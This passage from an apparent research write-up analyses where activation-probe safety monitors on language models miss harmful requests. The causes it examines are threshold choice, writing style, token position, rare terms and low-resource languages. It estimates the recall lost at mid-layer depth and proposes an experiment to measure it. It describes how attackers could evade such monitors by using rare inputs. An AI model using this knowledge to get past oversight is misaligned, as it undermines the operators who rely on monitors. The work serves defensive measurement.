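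Word counts did almost as well once trained on the same examples, and adding activations to them didn't measurably improve the results. The pairs must still contain differences in wording, so the middle layers may not represent the harm itself. But the test does show that a probe can fail badly on hard negatives for reasons unrelated to depth.

The original probes mostly failed through false alarms. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests from AdvBench, they caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones. Other types of classifier flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. An operator who measured only missed requests would conclude that the original probes worked and the other classifiers had a blind spot, although both were trained on the same broad data and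 read the same layers.

### Thresholds, style and token position

Thresholds can fail within a single language too. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. With their default threshold, the same probes caught 59 to 81%. The layer was the same both times, so most of the toxic prompts caught at the default threshold had been missed only because the first threshold was too high.

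At the lower threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Their AUROC on OR-Bench was only 0.67 to 0.84, so no threshold would have worked very well.

A classifier that uses every layer can also miss most harmful prompts at a strict threshold. ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier, runs each prompt through all its layers. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, it had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

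Unusual writing styles can also make probes fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style changed. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes on the largest model fell to chance. When Kumar added examples in varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC on styles absent from that data recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983.

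Kumar concludes that the original training data were too narrow. Probes trained on one domain often failed on another, which Kumar attributes to differences in how the activations represent deception in each domain, rather than to the domains needing different layers. Deception differs from harmful intent, so the result may not carry over to monitors of user requests.

Schwarz found a milder effect when spaces or underscores broke up the text of requests. The AUROC of a probe on Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.82 to about 0.73, although the model could still identify the harmful request in a pair about 98% of the time. The probe read at a relative depth of 0.75, which is hardly too early. But it used only the first 64 tokens, and the altered requests were longer, so it may have missed relevant text.

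A probe at any layer can miss harm because of which tokens it reads, as the Gemini probes' failures on long prompts showed. Doda (2026) found in *Before the Last Token* that a probe that reads only the final token of a prompt can miss evidence of harm at earlier tokens. The probes in Balani and Panda, Aziz and colleagues, and Oppong and colleagues all read only the final token. Some of the signal that seems to be missing in low-resource languages may therefore still be readable at the same layer, at the words that express the harm.

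## How large the blind spot could be

No published experiment appears to have measured how much recall a mid-layer monitor loses because unusual inputs resolve late, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If 5% of harmful inputs are rare, plausible delays reduce overall recall by between a few tenths of a percentage point and about four percentage points. The loss could be far larger if an attacker uses rare terms on purpose.

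### Counting only what a later layer would catch

A monitor misses some inputs that a probe at any other layer would miss too. To leave those out, sort harmful inputs into groups, such as requests whose danger depends on a rare term and all other requests. Let $\pi_g$ be group $g$'s share of harmful inputs and $R_g(x)$ the recall of a probe at relative depth $x$ on that group. The blind spot of a monitor at depth $m$ is then

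$$B = \sum_g \pi_g \left[ R_g(\text{late}) - R_g(m) \right].$$

The monitor and the later probe each need their own threshold, so that both flag the same share of harmless inputs. Suppose rare-term requests make up 5% of harmful inputs, and the later probe catches 80% of them while the monitor catches 50%. These requests would add 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points, to the blind spot.

Developers should use separate examples, not the test inputs, to choose which later layer to compare against. The last layer is not always the best choice. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour did best around layers 32 to 48, in the middle of the network, and slightly worse near the end. Measuring against the last layer could therefore make $B$ too small or even negative. Picking whichever later layer scores highest on the test inputs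 tends to make $B$ too large, because one of a dozen similar probes will score highest by luck.

### Why settling depth is the wrong clock

The high-stakes probe of Bajwa and Poesio worked well at a relative depth of 0.625, where even the predictions of high-frequency words had barely converged in the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues. We therefore can't assume that a monitor misses rare words just because it sits below the depth at which their predictions settle.

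Rare words converged later than common ones by about 0.06 to 0.29 of the depth, and a property that depends on a rare word might become readable later by a similar amount. Several models took about 0.2 of the depth to assemble four-fragment words, and the shift for rare words in the EEG study was also about 0.2, both within that range. None of these experiments measured harm, so applying their delays to a safety probe is an assumption.

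Some properties may be easiest to detect in a model's last layers, even in ordinary text. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes at every layer of four small models to recognise posts about self-harm in two collections of social media posts. The last or second-to-last layer did best in every model on both collections, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 on one and 0.92 to 0.97 on the other. A mid-layer monitor for self-harm would therefore lose some recall in these models, even though the example posts use everyday words.

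Part of this result may come from the method. The researchers did not rescale the activations, which usually grow with depth, and their training penalised large weights. This puts probes in lower layers at a disadvantage, because small activations need large weights. In Llama 3.2-3B, the average self-harm post and the average control post in the second collection were furthest apart, relative to the spread within each class, at layer 14 of 28. Probing late layers also did not solve the problem of unusual wording. In the harder collection, the posts that probes missed even at their best layer mostly used figurative language or referred to news, legal matters or pop culture.

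### From AUROC to recall

The blind spot is a difference in recall, but most studies of probes report AUROC. Converting AUROC to recall requires assuming how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless inputs and mean $d$ for harmful ones.

The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless inputs, so

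$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}), \qquad \text{recall at 1\%} = \Phi(d - 2.326).$$

An AUROC of 0.99 gives $d = 3.29$ and a recall of about 0.83. Recall falls to 0.12 at an AUROC of 0.79 and to 0.02 at 0.56. Those two lower AUROCs are close to what Balani and Panda found for Telugu and Amharic with hard negatives. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 scores the harmful input above the harmless one in almost four of every five pairs, but it would miss 88% of harmful inputs at this threshold.

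Llorente-Saguer measured both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate for several classifiers, so we can check the formula. The first two rows of the table are averages over 12 small models. The last row is for a probe direction taken from the base version of Gemma-3 and applied to the chat version.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall from the formula | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to maximise AUROC | 0.982 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
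| Difference-of-means probe | 0.975 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Latent Guard, another activation probe | 0.959 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 0.994 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ShieldGemma, a separate guard model | 0.939 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3 probe moved between versions | 0.922 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The formula underestimates recall by three to six points for probes used on the models they came from. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it gives 67.6% recall for Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe, exactly what they measured.

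The formula greatly overestimates recall for the Gemma-3 probe, which reached less than half of the predicted value when moved to another version of the model. Moving a probe from English to another language might have a similar effect. The estimates of 0.12 and 0.02 for low-resource languages may therefore be too high, although an error in either figure would not show that depth was the cause.

### A late signal, worked through

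To see what a delay might cost, suppose that the separation $d$ grows with relative depth $x$ along an S-shaped curve:

$$d(x) = \frac{3.29}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{x - 0.40 - s}{0.06}\right)}$$

The shape and all its constants are assumptions chosen for illustration, not fitted to data. Ordinary inputs have a delay $s$ of zero. Their separation reaches half its final value at a depth of 0.40, and rises from 12% to 88% of that value between depths of 0.28 and 0.52. The final value is 3.29, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. Rare inputs follow the same curve, delayed by $s$.

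The monitor reads at a depth of 0.625, the same as the high-stakes probe. The table's three delays are the smallest gap from the copying task, the largest gap, and their midpoint. The last column shows how much overall recall the monitor loses on rare inputs, compared with a probe at the last layer, if 5% of harmful inputs are rare.

| Delay $s$ | Recall at 0.625 | Recall at 0.75 | Recall at the last layer | Overall loss, in points |
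|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| 0.175 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 3.8 |

A delay of 0.06 hardly matters, because the separation is almost complete when the monitor reads it. With a delay of 0.29, the separation has reached only a quarter of its final value, and the monitor catches 7% of the rare inputs instead of 83%. Moving the monitor up to 0.75 would raise the catch rate to 53%, and moving it to 0.85 would raise it to 77%.

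A monitor at 0.625 also loses about 0.02 of recall on ordinary inputs, because their curve has not quite levelled off. Ordinary inputs make up 95% of harmful inputs, so this loss adds 1.9 points to the total blind spot. For short delays, most of the blind spot would therefore come from ordinary inputs. The calculation is sensitive to small differences here, so it is not evidence that real monitors at 0.625 lose this much recall on ordinary inputs.

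Suppose that the signal for rare inputs is weak, with an AUROC of 0.79 at every layer. The monitor then misses 88% of them, almost as many as under the longest delay. A probe at the last layer also misses 88%, so these inputs add nothing to the blind spot.

A poorly placed threshold can cause a similar loss of recall. If every score in the rare group, harmful or harmless, were one standard deviation lower, recall on that group would fall from 0.83 to 0.49 even at the last layer, the same recall as with a delay of 0.175.

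### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how many percentage points of overall recall are lost on rare inputs when assumptions are changed one at a time. The rare group again contains 5% of harmful inputs.

| Assumption | Delay 0.06 | Delay 0.175 | Delay 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary signal half complete at 0.25 instead of 0.40 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Signal rises over twice the range of depth | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
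| Monitor at 0.5 instead of 0.625 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| False-positive rate of 5% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Rare inputs also weak, with a final AUROC of 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The most important unknown is how much deeper the monitor reads than the point where the signal forms on ordinary inputs. If that signal is half complete at a depth of 0.25, even the longest delay causes a loss of only one point. Some properties may form this early. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe separated its training examples perfectly at a depth of 0.375, where the original curve would give an AUROC of only 0.82 on ordinary inputs.

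A monitor at half depth would do much worse under the original curve, but it would also catch only 67% of ordinary harmful inputs, so developers who compared layers on ordinary examples would notice and choose a later one. The dangerous case is a layer just late enough for the examples used to choose it, because the monitor would then miss rare inputs that resolve even modestly later.

The 5% false-positive rate roughly matches that of the first stage in Anthropic's cascade. This looser threshold reduces the loss from a moderate delay, because a partly formed signal can be enough to send an input for closer review. It helps little with the longest delay, for which the first stage would still send only 21% of the rare harmful inputs for review.

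In the last row, the signal is both late and weak. The group can then add at most half a point to the blind spot, because even the late probe catches only 12% of the group. In general, a group's contribution to the blind spot can't exceed its share of harmful inputs times the late probe's recall on that group. Rare inputs that the model doesn't resolve at any layer may be a serious safety problem, but a later probe would catch few of them.

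### How many harmful inputs are rare

The 5% share is also an assumption, and the losses in the tables scale with it. In the original scenario, the loss from the longest delay would be 0.8 points at a 1% share and 15 points at 20%. Published usage data give some idea of how common rare languages are, but very little idea of how common rare terms are.

More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, all less scarce in training data than Telugu or Amharic. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classes a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Telugu, Swahili and Burmese are among the languages it puts in this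 category.

Burmese is among the three languages whose share of ChatGPT users has grown fastest in relative terms since July 2023. OpenAI doesn't report the share itself, but it compared only languages with at least a million active users. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so a million would be less than 0.15% of them.

Collections of conversations suggest that low-resource languages are rare in traffic as well:

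- Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. English made up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%, while none of the other 93 languages reached 3%.
- In *WildChat* (2024), which covers about a million conversations with ChatGPT, 53% of turns were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian.
- *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection recorded on a public site for comparing models. English made up 76.3%, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

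None of these is a random sample of all chatbot use. People choose which conversations to share, and a site for comparing models attracts enthusiasts. Finding one such conversation in 600 is also compatible with a true share of up to about 0.9%.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, with up to 250 from each country, which gives small countries far more weight than they have in ordinary traffic. Even so, many languages appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages were almost absent. People in Asia and Africa used English more than its estimated prevalence in the population would suggest, particularly where models handled the local language badly. Models have improved since, so these habits may have changed.

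These figures make it likely that low-resource languages account for no more than a few percent of ordinary traffic, and perhaps less than 1%. But the formula uses their share of harmful inputs, which could be larger. If 1% of all requests were in these languages and those requests were five times as likely to be harmful as the rest, they would make up 4.8% of harmful requests.

Attackers have a reason to create such an imbalance. When Ifebi and colleagues translated harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in well-resourced languages, but over 70% on average in the less-resourced half of the language groups. An attacker can also send only rare inputs. Under the longest delay in the scenario, the monitor's recall against that attacker would be 7%, whatever its recall on the rest of the traffic.

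Even with an exact figure for languages, it would be hard to calculate how much detection is lost because a monitor reads a middle layer. Ifebi and colleagues trained separate probes for each language at every layer, so their results don't depend on how well an English probe transfers to other languages. AUROC was at least 0.85 from early layers onward for all but the least-resourced group. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in late layers. A later monitor would not help with these languages and might do worse, so their contribution to the blind spot could be zero or negative.

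There seem to be no usage data for the remaining case, rare terms in familiar languages. The available breakdowns by topic are too coarse to identify them. Yan and colleagues sort requests into seven broad groups, the largest being seeking information (39.6%), and put 19.0% under "other" or "unknown". Daepp and Slaughter distinguish purposes such as schooling, paid work and leisure. A question about usufruct could fall under several of these headings, none of which would show that the word is rare.

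### An experiment that would measure it

A fairly small experiment could estimate the recall part of the formula. Each request would have four versions that differ only in one phrase. In the request about the aunt, the form might end her lease, her usufruct, her magazine subscription or her numismatics subscription. The first two are harmful and the last two harmless, and each pair contains one common term and one rare one. Without the rare harmless version, a probe could score well by flagging every rare word.

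Researchers could choose the terms from frequency bands like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and match them for length, number of fragments and surprisal. To count frequencies, they would need a model with public training data, ideally one larger than the Pythia models and trained to answer requests.

They would then train probes at every layer on examples from all the frequency bands, with several random seeds per layer, and test them on terms not in the training examples. The probes should read every token from the term onward, not only the final one.

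The number of examples matters more than it would for AUROC. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean two or three false alarms, and a single odd prompt could move the threshold a long way. Several thousand harmless prompts would make the threshold much more reliable. If a middle and a late probe disagree on 15% of harmful rare-term requests, about 460 such requests would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in recall.

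In a plot of recall against depth, the rise in the rare-term curve from the monitor's layer to the later layer is the recall lost by reading the earlier layer. If the curve stays low at every layer, the threshold is poorly set if the probes still rank the rare requests well, and the signal is weak if they don't.

Ifebi and colleagues have built something close to this. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, such as a letter that incites violence and one that encourages peace. But the requests in each pair differ in plain, common words, which may make them too easy to tell apart. The study also compares languages rather than rare and common terms.

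Another of their tests comes closer, because it translates only the words that make a request harmful and leaves the rest in English. The harm then depends on a few unfamiliar words in a familiar sentence. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 82% of these mixed requests with Yoruba words and 85% with Zulu words. The published layer-by-layer probe results cover only fully translated requests. Running the same probes on the mixed requests would be an easy first test of whether the harm becomes detectable only in later layers, though it would still use foreign words in place of rare English ones.

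The companies that run the monitors would have to supply the shares $\pi_g$. A company could run a late probe alongside its mid-layer monitor on a random sample of traffic, with both set to the same false-positive rate, and have reviewers check the inputs where the two disagree. Few requests in ordinary traffic are harmful, so the sample would have to be large.
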